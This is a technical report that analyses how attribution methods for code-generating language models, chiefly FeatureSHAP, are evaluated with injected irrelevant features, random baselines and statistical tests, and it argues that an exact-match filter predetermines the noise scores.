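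Irrelevant code harms performance less in some settings. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) placed an irrelevant snippet at the start, middle or end of a long collection of Java or COBOL code and asked questions about it. Most models' performance was fairly stable wherever the snippet appeared, but with 128,000 tokens of context, performance generally dropped when the snippet came at the end.

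Individual answers can change even when average accuracy stays stable. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from general knowledge and reasoning tests. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the accuracy of xAI's Grok 4.20 changed by only 0.1 percentage points. But it fell by 21.4 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, while gains on other questions offset the losses. Even GPT-5.5, the most consistently stable of the models they ran without reasoning, lost 10.0 points on its worst tenth. These were not code tasks, and the added text was far longer than a sentence, but dead code could also change many individual summaries despite its small average effects.

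Zhang and colleagues also controlled for chance variation, which the exact-match filter does not do. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the added text, used these to estimate how much change would appear by chance, and subtracted that from their measurements.

The questions affected also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. If code tasks behave similarly, the filter keeps a largely different set of prompts for each model, so comparing noise scores between models also means comparing different sets of prompts.

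### What exact match costs, and the alternatives

The filter keeps the cases in which the model is least sensitive to the injected text, and these may be easier than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found a modest rank correlation (0.21) between a model's uncertainty about a question and how much irrelevant text changed its performance. For code, the retained prompts might be those that ask for routine functions, where the model is rarely unsure of the next token. Vitale and colleagues do not compare the retained prompts with the rejected ones, so the extent of this bias is unknown. The filter also affects the scores, because leave-one-out scoring repeats the comparison the filter already made.

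Exact match also rejects harmless rewordings. Suppose a model first writes this function:

```python
def sort_desc(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers, reverse=True)
```

If the model calls the parameter `nums` after the injection, the case fails the filter even though the function behaves identically when given a list. Vitale and colleagues decided against exact match as a comparator for much the same reason. Exact match is still defensible as a filter, because a filter has to establish that there are no differences, not grade them as a comparator does.

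A more lenient filter could keep a case if both versions of the generated code gave the same results on unit tests, short programs that check a function's behaviour. It would keep the case with the renamed parameter and probably many others. Robustness studies often judge generated code by such tests. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025), for example, examines whether inserted comments affect the functional correctness of the code a model writes.

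The correct attribution would then no longer be known. The new parameter name would lower the CodeBLEU similarity, so in that sense the injected sentence did influence the output, and a small positive score for it would be right, but nobody could say how small. The comparator would have to use the unit tests too. Counting the tests passed would give finer grades than a single pass or fail, although two programs can pass the same tests and still differ on inputs that the tests do not cover.

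Summaries present the same problem. "Returns the average of a list" and "Computes the mean of the given numbers" mean the same thing, so a filter based on meaning would keep both. *When Names Disappear* (2025) applies a similar standard to summaries of code with obscured names. In two examples from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the summaries still captured the algorithm's purpose, whereas summaries of code from the ClassEval benchmark tended to narrate it line by line. But such a filter needs either a person or model to judge meaning or a minimum BERTScore. With a minimum of 0.95, an injected feature could lower the similarity by up to 0.05 and still count as irrelevant.

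For code, a possible compromise is to remove comments from the generated output, standardise its formatting and local names, and use the result in both the filter and the comparator. Lam and colleagues already do the first two steps to their programs, by parsing and regenerating each one before they alter it. The test would then keep cases in which only a comment, the spacing or a local name had changed, and removing the injected feature would still leave a similarity of exactly 1. Summaries have no comparable standard form, so if their criterion is looser than exact match, the correct leave-one-out score is no longer certain to be zero.

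## What random scores achieve, and what it means to outperform them

In a case that passes the exact-match filter, the correct leave-one-out score for the injected feature is zero. Methods sometimes give it a nonzero score, and a noise score of 0.05 or 0.15 means little without the random baseline, which shows what a method with no information would get.

### The chance level

In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale and colleagues give each feature a random number between 0 and 1, then divide it by the sum of all the numbers so that the scores add up to 1:

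$$R_i=\frac{U_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}U_j}$$

Here $R_i$ is the random score of feature $i$, $U_i$ is its random number, and $n$ is the number of features, including the injected one. Vitale and colleagues do not name the distribution of the random numbers, so the calculations below assume a uniform distribution, in which every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Suppose the three sentences of the sorting prompt get the numbers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. These add up to 1.6, so the zebra sentence scores 0.3/1.6, or about 0.19. A second draw would give it a different score, but its average over many draws is one third. With $n$ features, each has an expected score of $1/n$, because all $n$ numbers come from the same distribution and the scores always add up to 1.

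The chance level therefore depends only on the number of features, not on the model, the task or the wording of the injected text. A noise score of 0.10 is well below chance for a prompt with three features and exactly at chance for a prompt with ten.

When inputs have different numbers of features, $n$, the chance level is the average of $1/n$, which can be well above the value for an input of average size. If half the inputs have three features and half have twelve, random scores average 0.21, while the value at the average size of 7.5 features is 0.13. The random means in Vitale and colleagues' study range from 0.146 to 0.194, as we would expect from inputs with between five and seven features. The filter keeps different inputs for each model, so each model has its own chance level, and a noise score should be compared with the random baseline for the same cases.

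We can also work out how often random scores are very low. Let $T$ be the sum of the random numbers for the other $n-1$ features. The injected feature scores below some threshold $t$ when its own number is below $\frac{t}{1-t}T$. For thresholds up to $1/n$ this limit never exceeds 1, so it is also the probability of drawing a number below it. On average $T$ is $(n-1)/2$, which gives

$$P(R_i<t)=\frac{t\,(n-1)}{2\,(1-t)}\qquad\text{for } t\le \tfrac1n$$

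With six features, a random score falls below 0.01 about 2.5% of the time, below 0.05 about 13% of the time, and below 0.10 about 28% of the time. The formula gives exactly one half at $t=1/n$, so the median random score for inputs of a single size is also $1/n$. In Vitale and colleagues' results, the random median is slightly below the random mean in every setting, probably because their inputs vary in size.

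Random scoring thus produces a score below 0.01 in about one case in 40. An average over many cases is much more informative. With six features, random scores have a standard deviation of a little under 0.1, so the mean of 200 of them has a standard error of about 0.007. A method with a mean of 0.14 over 200 such cases would be clearly better than the random mean of 0.167, but it would still give the irrelevant sentence most of an average feature's credit. With hundreds of cases, even a small improvement over the random baseline can be statistically significant.

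### How the study compares two sets of scores

Vitale and colleagues report the mean and median noise score for each method, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test with Holm's correction, and an effect size called Cliff's delta. Five invented cases show how these work.

| Case | Method's noise score | Random score | Difference | Rank by size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | -0.12 | 3 |
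| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | -0.20 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | -0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | -0.08 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | +0.25 | 5 |

The method's mean is 0.08, against 0.13 for random scores, and its median is 0, against 0.12. Without the fifth case, the method's mean would be about 0.01 and its median would still be 0.

The paired Wilcoxon test compares the two scores for each case. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. Here the sums are 10 for the negative differences and 5 for the positive ones. If the two methods were interchangeable, a difference of any given size would be equally likely to have either sign, and the two sums would be similar. The p-value is the probability of sums at least as unequal as the observed ones under that assumption. Five cases are too few for a conclusion, because even if all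 five differences were negative, the two-sided p-value would be 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Cliff's delta ignores the pairing. It compares every score from one method with every score from the other:

$$\delta=\frac{\#(x_i>y_j)-\#(x_i<y_j)}{n_x\,n_y}$$

- $x_i$ and $y_j$ are noise scores from the first and second method.
- $\#$ stands for the number of pairs that meet the condition in brackets.
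- $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of scores from each method.

The five cases give 25 pairs. The method's score is higher than the random one in 5 and lower in 20, so delta is $(5-20)/25=-0.6$. A delta of -1 would mean that every score from the method was lower than every random score, and a delta of 0 would mean that higher and lower scores were equally common. Software engineering researchers usually call an absolute value below 0.147 negligible, below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium, and anything higher large. The labels in Vitale and colleagues' results fit these cut-offs.

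With many comparisons, some will have a low p-value by luck, so Holm's correction adjusts the p-values for the number of tests. It multiplies the smallest of $m$ p-values by $m$, the next by $m-1$, and so on. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. For example, three tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 have adjusted values of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06, so only the first remains below 0.05.

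Neither the Wilcoxon test nor Cliff's delta fully accounts for the size of the differences. In the table, the fifth case would have the same rank and the same effect on delta if the method had given the injected feature 0.95 instead of 0.35.

### A guess that looks like a good method

This weakness can make an uninformed method look good. The following example calculation is original to this report.

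A method could give all the credit to one feature picked at random, without running the model or reading the text. With six features, its noise score would be 1 in the sixth of cases where it picks the injected feature and 0 in the rest. The table compares this method with the random baseline, using expected values for 200 cases.

| Measure | Random baseline | One-feature guess |
|---|---|---|
| Mean noise score | 0.167 | 0.167 |
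| Median noise score | 0.167 | 0 |
| Cases with a score of exactly 0 | none | 83% |
| Cliff's delta against random | | -0.67 (large) |
| Wilcoxon test against random | | 4.8 standard errors in favour of the guess |

Random scores are always between 0 and 1, so the guess is lower than any random score when it misses the injected feature, which happens 5/6 of the time, and higher when it hits, which happens 1/6 of the time. Cliff's delta is therefore $1/6-5/6=-2/3$.

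In the Wilcoxon test, about 33 of the 200 differences are positive. They are mostly around 0.8, far larger than the negative ones, so they take the highest ranks, 168 to 200, which add up to about 6,100. If the two methods were interchangeable, the expected sum would be 10,050 with a standard error of about 820, so the shortfall is almost five standard errors. Because the test converts each difference to a rank, an error of 0.8 counts only slightly more than an advantage of 0.3. Even 54 cases, the smallest sample in Vitale and colleagues' study, would give a shortfall of about 2.5 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level before correction.

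The test correctly detects that the two sets of scores have different distributions, but this difference does not show that the guess is better at identifying irrelevant inputs.

Any method with no information about which feature was injected has an expected noise score of $1/n$, however it distributes the credit. This is because the scores must add up to 1 and the injected feature is equally likely to be in any of the $n$ positions. A mean reliably below $1/n$ therefore requires some information about which feature was injected.

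The mean alone isn't enough to judge a method. A method that gives every injected feature 0.05 has the same mean as one that gives 0 in 95% of cases and 1 in the other 5%. A developer could safely ignore the small scores from the first method, but the second would sometimes attribute the entire output to an irrelevant feature. When scores are uneven, the mean also varies more between samples. For the one-feature guess, a sample of 200 cases could easily have a mean as low as 0.11 or as high as 0.22.

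A low median and a large delta are therefore evidence of a good method only if the mean is also well below chance. FeatureSHAP meets this condition, with means between 0.009 and 0.049. Its deltas against random scores, between -0.7 and -0.9, would be much weaker evidence alone, because the one-feature guess reaches -0.67 with six features and -0.83 with twelve.

Changing the random baseline could also expose the guess. An evaluator could shuffle the scores that a method gives to a prompt's features. Shuffling preserves the number of zeros and the concentration of the credit, but destroys any link between a score and its feature. Shuffling a one-feature guess produces another one-feature guess, so the expected delta between the two is zero.

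Under the scaling rule assumed earlier for FeatureSHAP, at least one feature in every input scores exactly zero. Applying the same rule to uniform random numbers gives the injected feature a zero in one case out of $n$, but leaves both its mean and median at $1/n$, so the scaling alone could not produce FeatureSHAP's median of zero.

### Simple baselines that carry information

Random scores are a weak baseline because they contain no information. A mean below $1/n$ shows that a method's scores contain some information about which feature is out of place, but that information need not come from the model. It could come from the feature's length, position or vocabulary. A rule based on any of these could also serve as a baseline, and would need no model runs.

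The earlier description of a file-searching function has nine features totalling 114 words. Adding the eleven-word zebra sentence makes ten features, so the chance level is 0.10. Several simple rules would score the sentence as follows.

| Rule | Noise score | What a low score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.10 expected | nothing |
| Equal scores | 0.10 | nothing |
| Credit in proportion to length | 0.088 | injected features are shorter than average |
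| All credit to the longest feature | 0 | injected features are rarely the longest |
| All credit to the first feature | 0.10 expected | the filter removes cases with the injection in first place |
| Credit for content words shared with other features | 0 | injected text is off topic |

Equal scores have the same mean as random scores, without the variation from random draws. An evaluator can therefore calculate the mean without drawing random numbers, by computing $1/n$ for each case and taking the average. If all inputs have the same number of features, Cliff's delta between equal and random scores is zero.

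The length limit on injected features works well against a rule that assigns credit in proportion to length. An injected feature of average length receives exactly $1/n$, the chance level. The three-token margin around the average matters more when features are short. In the averaging function, whose four features have 24 tokens in total, a three-token injection would receive 0.11 and a nine-token one 0.27, compared with a chance level of 0.20.

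However, an injected feature that matches the average length is seldom the longest, so a cruder rule that gives all the credit to the longest feature could still score well. In the file-searching prompt, the injected feature may have 10 to 15 words, but the longest original feature has 22, so this rule would score a perfect zero whatever the model did. In the averaging function, the longest original feature has eight tokens, so the rule would fail only if the injected feature had nine, or if it had eight and the rule chose it in the tie.

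This matters for real methods because deleting a long feature often removes more information and changes the output more, so a link between length and attribution can be entirely correct. But without a longest-feature baseline, nobody can tell how much of a method's low noise score could come from length alone. Matching the injected feature's length to that of a randomly chosen original feature, instead of to the average, would largely remove this advantage.

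Random placement gives similar protection against rules based on position. The zebra sentence could go in any of ten places, so before filtering, a rule that always credits the first feature would hit it one time in ten. If a strange opening sentence changes the output more often than one in the middle, the filter will discard more of the cases where the zebra sentence comes first, and the rule will score below chance on the rest.

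Position affects some attribution methods. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) examined gradient attribution, which scores a token by how strongly a small change to it would affect the prediction. In many of the poor results, the method gave the highest scores to function words such as "a" at the start of a sentence instead of the words that expressed a review's sentiment.

A word-overlap rule would do very well on nonsensical injection, since the zebra sentence shares no content words with a prompt about JSON files. The rule is less reliable on cross-sample injection because programming requirements share words such as "return" and "list". In source code, variable names can reveal the injected feature. The borrowed line `count = len(rows)` contains two names that appear nowhere else in the averaging function, whereas `total = 1` would fit in. Vitale and colleagues raise the same concern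 about their language-model baseline, which can recognise injected text because it looks out of place, without assessing whether the explained model depended on it.

Researchers who train a separate model to produce attributions have to deal with this shortcut directly. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a network to judge how well the sentences of a prompt fit those of a response. Because the network could learn merely to match topics, they train it on parts of prompts and responses, contrasting each true combination with mismatched ones. FeatureSHAP does not need such training because it computes its scores by rerunning the explained model. It therefore has no direct access to word overlap, although a length or position baseline would still help to interpret its results.

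### Real methods that lose to random scores

An influential study of image models showed that the random baseline is hard enough to beat to be worth including. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with a constant colour, in both the training and the test images, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered data. If the method has found the informative pixels, the new model's accuracy should fall sharply.

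Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the model. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original model had an accuracy of 76.68%. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% after retraining on such images. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, not from lost information.

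"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" compared 18 versions of attribution methods with random rankings on three image datasets. Each condition involved removing the highest-ranked pixels and training five new models on the altered images. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random rankings, because removing the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random, at every level of removal. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work.

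Integrated gradients satisfies the requirement that variables without influence get zero credit, but it still did worse than random rankings on this test. Only two families of methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly outperformed random rankings. Both add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting scores. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, was still worse than random.

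Hooker and colleagues included a second control, the Sobel filter, which highlights edges in an image. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than this filter either. The filter is a baseline that uses information about the input but none about the model, as the longest-feature rule would be for code.

The ROAR paper acknowledges that the retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions, so it may use information that the original model ignored. Redundant pixels can also hide a good ranking's effect until the test has removed all of them. These are reasons for caution in explaining why a method did worse than random rankings, but the random comparison is still needed to show that it did.

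### Randomising the model instead of the scores

A random baseline replaces the attribution method's scores with random ones and keeps the model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead replaced a trained network's weights with random values and ran the attribution method again. If the method explains what the network has learned, its output should change substantially.

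"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the new attributions with the original ones. Attributions from plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses a late layer of the network, changed as they should. Those from guided backpropagation and its variant Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Their images resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no model.

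In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real relationship between images and labels, so its attributions should differ from those of a normal network. In these tests, the images produced by integrated gradients still showed the outline of the object after randomisation, so someone judging by eye might have accepted them, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones.

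A model-randomisation test would detect every simple rule in the table above except random scores, which change with each draw regardless of the model. The longest feature is the same whichever model processes the prompt, so a rule based on length would give identical scores for a trained and an untrained model. Model randomisation therefore complements a random baseline, which detects methods without information, by detecting methods whose information comes only from the input.

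Passing the randomisation test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data and the task. When the researchers built images containing several objects and trained models to classify only one of them, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. They saw no reason in these results to prefer either method.

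Applying the test to code models would be difficult. Developers cannot randomise the weights of a commercial model such as GPT-4.1-nano. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, and deleting any part of the prompt would probably produce different gibberish, so attributions would change for uninteresting reasons. A more useful version might compare attributions for two trained models that write different code for the same prompt. If the scores hardly differed, the method would probably be responding mainly to the prompt.

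### Random comparisons in recent papers

Attribution papers published in 2026 use random comparisons in several ways, and chance has a different value in each.

Basu and Chakraborty use repeated draws. For each text, they keep the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, remove the others, and measure how much of the model's original prediction survives. They then do the same with 50 random sets of equally many tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method's choice beats, so chance is about 50%. They also compute a p-value:

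$$p=\frac{1+b}{M+1}$$

Here, $M$ is the number of random sets and $b$ is the number that do at least as well as the method's choice. In their worked example, a film review, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 46 of 50 random sets. They describe this 92% win rate as strong evidence, but the p-value for this single text is 5/51, or about 0.10. With 50 random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02.

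The paper tests two attribution methods on seven language models and four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the win rate was below 50%, which the paper calls worse than random. Six of the 18 were between 47% and 50%, so "close to chance" would describe them better. Others were far lower, such as the 29.5% for gradient attribution with GPT-2 on a dataset of logical inferences.

The same paper compares this approach with ERASER, an older benchmark that reports raw scores without a random comparison. In 120 tests on the reasoning steps of larger models, the two disagreed in 53, and ERASER gave the favourable verdict in 49 of those. Removing anything tended to damage the output, so random removals also had high raw scores. Even with a random comparison, results can depend on other choices in a test's design. For Llama 3.2 on the inference dataset, the win rate was 86.4% when Basu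 and Chakraborty deleted the remaining tokens and 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other texts.

Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) use fewer draws in *XU-RS*. Their method identifies the tokens that most affect a model's uncertainty about a medical question. On 100 questions per model, they blanked out the highest-ranked token and compared the change in uncertainty with the average change from 20 random tokens. The highest-ranked token had the larger effect, by 0.038 for one model and 0.045 for the other on a scale from 0 to 1. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

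Achara and colleagues say they did not match the random tokens for meaning, position or section of the prompt. A rule that always chose a token from the answer options, for example, might also beat the average random token. Matching them on these properties would make the comparison stricter, as Vitale and colleagues' length limit does for injected features.

In *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the features are internal components of a language model instead of parts of a prompt. The main measure is the area under a curve that shows how much of the model's behaviour survives as more components remain active. A random ordering still scores about 0.25, because the last point on the curve always includes every component. On the benchmark's leaderboard, the paper's method averaged 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95, so both are far above chance. The paper also compares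 methods using a paired Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction, as Vitale and colleagues did.

Arora and colleagues cite a theoretical reason for making such comparisons. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that a complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing about how a model would respond to nearby inputs. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total effect, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. Exact Shapley values have both properties, so their mathematical foundation does not guarantee that they outperform chance at every task.

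*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asks language models to state which pieces of supplied information influenced their answers. It counts two kinds of error, omitting a piece that had influence and naming one that had none. Its measure, balanced accuracy, is 1 minus the average of the two error rates. A model scores 0.50 if it names pieces at random, always names every piece, or never names any.

The noise score measures credit given to inputs that had no influence, but not credit withheld from inputs that had some. Because scores must add up to 1, a method can't give every feature zero, but it can still credit the wrong original feature. For example, a method that attributed a whole sorting function to "Put the largest number first" and nothing to the sentence that asks for the function would get a perfect noise score of zero.

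## What the FeatureSHAP study found, and how its filter affects the scores

In every setting Vitale and colleagues tested, FeatureSHAP gave injected features far less credit than the random baseline did. However, the exact-match filter may have determined most of this result in advance. If FeatureSHAP removes only one feature at a time, it repeats a comparison the filter has already made, so the injected feature should score zero whatever it contains.

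### Noise scores for four models

The table gives each method's mean noise score from *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* for Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters and for GPT-4.1-nano. All four models used greedy decoding.

| Task | Model | Nonsensical: FeatureSHAP | Nonsensical: random | Nonsensical: TokenSHAP | Cross-sample: FeatureSHAP | Cross-sample: random | Cross-sample: TokenSHAP |
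|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Qwen 3B | 0.011 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.157 | 0.067 |
| | Qwen 7B | 0.021 | 0.161 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.170 | 0.096 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.029 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.107 |
| Code summarisation | Qwen 3B | 0.049 | 0.173 | 0.070 | 0.034 | 0.163 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen 7B | 0.021 | 0.194 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.180 | 0.056 |
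| | Qwen 32B | 0.017 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.166 | 0.049 |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.034 | 0.181 | 0.097 | 0.035 | 0.190 | 0.123 |

The random means are close to the chance level of $1/n$. FeatureSHAP's means are between 6% and 28% of the random mean for the same cases, and TokenSHAP's are between 21% and 67%. FeatureSHAP scores lower than both the random baseline and TokenSHAP in all 16 settings, and the differences are statistically significant after Holm's correction. Its median is 0 in every setting, so at least half of the injected features received no credit.

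The December 2025 preprint had no TokenSHAP results. Vitale and colleagues added them in the journal version without changing the other noise scores or the numbers of cases. They also dropped a remark that the random baseline becomes "weakly informative" with cross-sample injection. The remark was fair, because random scores do not get harder to beat when the injected text looks more plausible.

Vitale and colleagues expected cross-sample injection to be harder than nonsensical injection. It was for TokenSHAP, whose mean is higher with cross-sample injection in seven of the eight combinations of task and model, and about twice as high for the 7B model on code generation. FeatureSHAP's mean is lower in five combinations, equal in one and higher in two. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of injection leave different cases after filtering, but we would expect this pattern from leave-one-out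 scoring. Although a borrowed requirement looks more relevant than a sentence about zebras, the filter keeps only cases where removing the injected text leaves the output unchanged, so a leave-one-out method should score both kinds similarly.

Model size has no consistent effect. On summarisation, FeatureSHAP's mean falls as the Qwen models get larger, from 0.049 to 0.017 with nonsensical injection. On code generation, the smallest model has one of the lowest means.

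### Asking a language model for the scores

For cross-sample injection, Vitale and colleagues added a stronger comparison by asking GPT-5-mini, a small commercial language model from OpenAI, to assign the scores. It received a prompt, the output of the model being explained and a list of the features, and had to score each feature from 0 to 1 so that the scores added up to 1. It had no worked examples and could not rerun the model.

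The table compares its noise scores with FeatureSHAP's. A negative Cliff's delta favours FeatureSHAP.

| Task | Model | FeatureSHAP mean | GPT-5-mini mean | GPT-5-mini median | Adjusted p-value | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Qwen 3B | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.020 | < 0.05 | -0.5 |
| | Qwen 7B | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.010 | < 0.05 | -0.4 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.010 | < 0.05 | -0.4 |
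| | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.868 | -0.1 |
| Code summarisation | Qwen 3B | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.133 | -0.4 |
| | Qwen 7B | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.020 | < 0.05 | -0.6 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.020 | < 0.05 | -0.6 |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.020 | < 0.05 | -0.4 |

The mean noise score over the eight rows is 0.022 for FeatureSHAP, 0.024 for GPT-5-mini, 0.082 for TokenSHAP and 0.167 for random scores. GPT-5-mini, which only reads the text, therefore does almost as well on this test as FeatureSHAP, which reruns the model for every feature.

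GPT-5-mini has the lower mean in three rows. The largest gap in its favour is on code generation with GPT-4.1-nano, but that setting has only 54 cases. Across those cases, the injected features' scores total about 1.35 for FeatureSHAP and 0.76 for GPT-5-mini, so one or two high scores could explain the difference.

All the significant differences favour FeatureSHAP, even on summarisation with GPT-4.1-nano, where its mean is slightly higher. This is because GPT-5-mini often gives an unimportant feature a score of 0.01 or 0.02, while FeatureSHAP gives it exactly 0. Cliff's delta counts 0 against 0.02 as a full win for FeatureSHAP, although a developer would ignore both scores. On summarisation with the 3B model, FeatureSHAP's scores are also usually lower, but a few high ones raise its mean and take high ranks in the Wilcoxon test, which finds no significant difference.

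In their conclusions, Vitale and colleagues list GPT-5-mini among the methods that FeatureSHAP outperforms. In their summary of this experiment, they say that FeatureSHAP does as well as GPT-5-mini or better, which is closer to the figures.

Vitale and colleagues reply that GPT-5-mini can spot out-of-place text without assessing the model, whereas FeatureSHAP derives its scores from the model's own responses, and users can inspect each step. The instructions to GPT-5-mini support this argument, because it was asked how much each feature contributes to "the meaning captured in the model output", which concerns relevance rather than influence.

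It is also unclear which prompt GPT-5-mini was given, because Vitale and colleagues describe it as "the prompt from the benchmark". If this was the original prompt, GPT-5-mini could have identified the injected feature because it was on the list but missing from the prompt. If it was the altered prompt, GPT-5-mini had to judge the feature by its content.

Their argument is a good reason to prefer FeatureSHAP for explaining a model, but the noise score can't show that advantage. The two approaches should differ most when odd-looking text changes the output, because GPT-5-mini would probably rate that text as irrelevant, while FeatureSHAP would detect the change. The exact-match filter discards all of these cases, including most of the prompts with nonsensical sentences.

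### How the filter can fix the score in advance

Leave-one-out scoring and the exact-match filter make the same comparison:

1. The filter runs the model on the original input and on the input with the injected feature. It keeps the case only if the two outputs are identical.
2. FeatureSHAP takes the altered input and its output as the thing to explain.
3. To score the injected feature, FeatureSHAP removes it. This restores the original input.
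4. The model returns its original output, which the filter has already found to be identical to the output under explanation. The comparator therefore returns a similarity of 1.
5. No similarity can be higher than 1, so no other feature can have a lower raw score. If FeatureSHAP sets the lowest raw score to zero, the injected feature scores zero.

In symbols, let $P$ be the original input, $P+z$ the same input with the injected feature $z$, and $M$ the model. The filter requires $M(P+z)=M(P)$. The similarity after removal of $z$ is then

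$$s_z=\operatorname{sim}\bigl(M(P),\,M(P+z)\bigr)=1$$

and the scaling rule assumed earlier gives

$$a_z=\frac{s_{\max}-s_z}{\sum_j (s_{\max}-s_j)}=\frac{1-1}{\sum_j (1-s_j)}=0$$

as long as removing at least one other feature changes the output. The result is the same if FeatureSHAP instead sets negative raw scores to zero, because the raw score of a feature with a similarity of 1 is never positive.

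This holds for any injected text, any deterministic model, and any comparator that gives identical outputs the highest similarity. A low noise score is therefore no evidence that CodeBLEU or BERTScore was a good choice. A much cruder method would also score zero if it deleted each feature in turn, gave no credit to features whose removal left the output unchanged, and divided the credit equally among the rest.

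Under these conditions, the comparison with random scores does not show how well FeatureSHAP identifies irrelevant inputs, because the filter identifies them and FeatureSHAP's scores repeat the filter's result.

### Exact Shapley values would not give the same guarantee

A method that runs every coalition also makes comparisons that the filter has not made. The exact Shapley value of the injected feature consists of two parts:

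$$\phi_z=\frac1n\,\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{z\})\bigr]+\sum_{S\subsetneq N\setminus\{z\}} w(S)\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{z\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

- $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, including $z$.
- $v$ is the payoff, here the similarity to the output under explanation.
- $S$ stands for each coalition that lacks $z$ and at least one other feature.
- $w(S)$ is the Shapley weight of that coalition.

The filter makes the first part zero, but this comparison has a weight of only $1/n$, and the filter does not control the remaining $(n-1)/n$.

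A nonzero score can therefore be correct, most clearly when the injected sentence repeats a real one. Suppose cross-sample injection adds "Sort in descending order" to the two real sentences of the sorting prompt, and the case passes the filter. The scores below use the invented payoffs from the earlier example and give the new sentence the same payoff as the instruction it repeats.

| Sentence | Exact Shapley value | Leave-one-out score after scaling |
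|---|---|---|
| Write a function that sorts a list of numbers | 0.73 | 1 |
| Put the largest number first | 0.13 | 0 |
| Sort in descending order (injected) | 0.13 | 0 |

The exact method divides the credit for the sort order between the two equivalent sentences, while leave-one-out gives both zero. Under the noise score, the 0.13 counts as an error, although it is the correct Shapley value, and leave-one-out scores better for a zero that it also gives to the original instruction.

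Cross-sample injection is more likely to produce such cases than nonsensical injection. A requirement borrowed from another sample often passes the filter because the prompt already implies it or the model would have met it anyway. Nonsense can also have a small Shapley value if it affects what the model writes when prompted with a fragment such as "Note that:", but it is unlikely to replace a real instruction.

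### Which coalitions did the study use?

So it matters a lot whether the noise tests used leave-one-out scoring or exact Shapley values. The table shows the conflict noted earlier, between a sampling ratio of 0 and an exclusion rule meant for exact values, along with two further statements from the journal version.

| Part of the paper | Statement | Method it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Model settings | The sampling ratio is 0, so only the essential combinations run | leave-one-out |
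| Case filtering | Inputs with more than 12 features are excluded because exact values require all coalitions | exact Shapley values |
| Cost study | FeatureSHAP runs about seven coalitions per prompt and five per function | leave-one-out |
| Advice to tool builders | The experiments achieved competitive quality at a low sampling ratio | leave-one-out or light sampling |

The run counts in the cost study are hard to reconcile with exact values. Exact scoring needs one run for each non-empty coalition of features. Three features have seven such coalitions, so exact scoring could average seven runs only if prompts averaged at most three features. After injection they would average at most four, and random scores would average at least 0.25, but the highest random mean on code generation is 0.180. Leave-one-out scoring needs one run per feature, which fits both the run counts and the random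 means.

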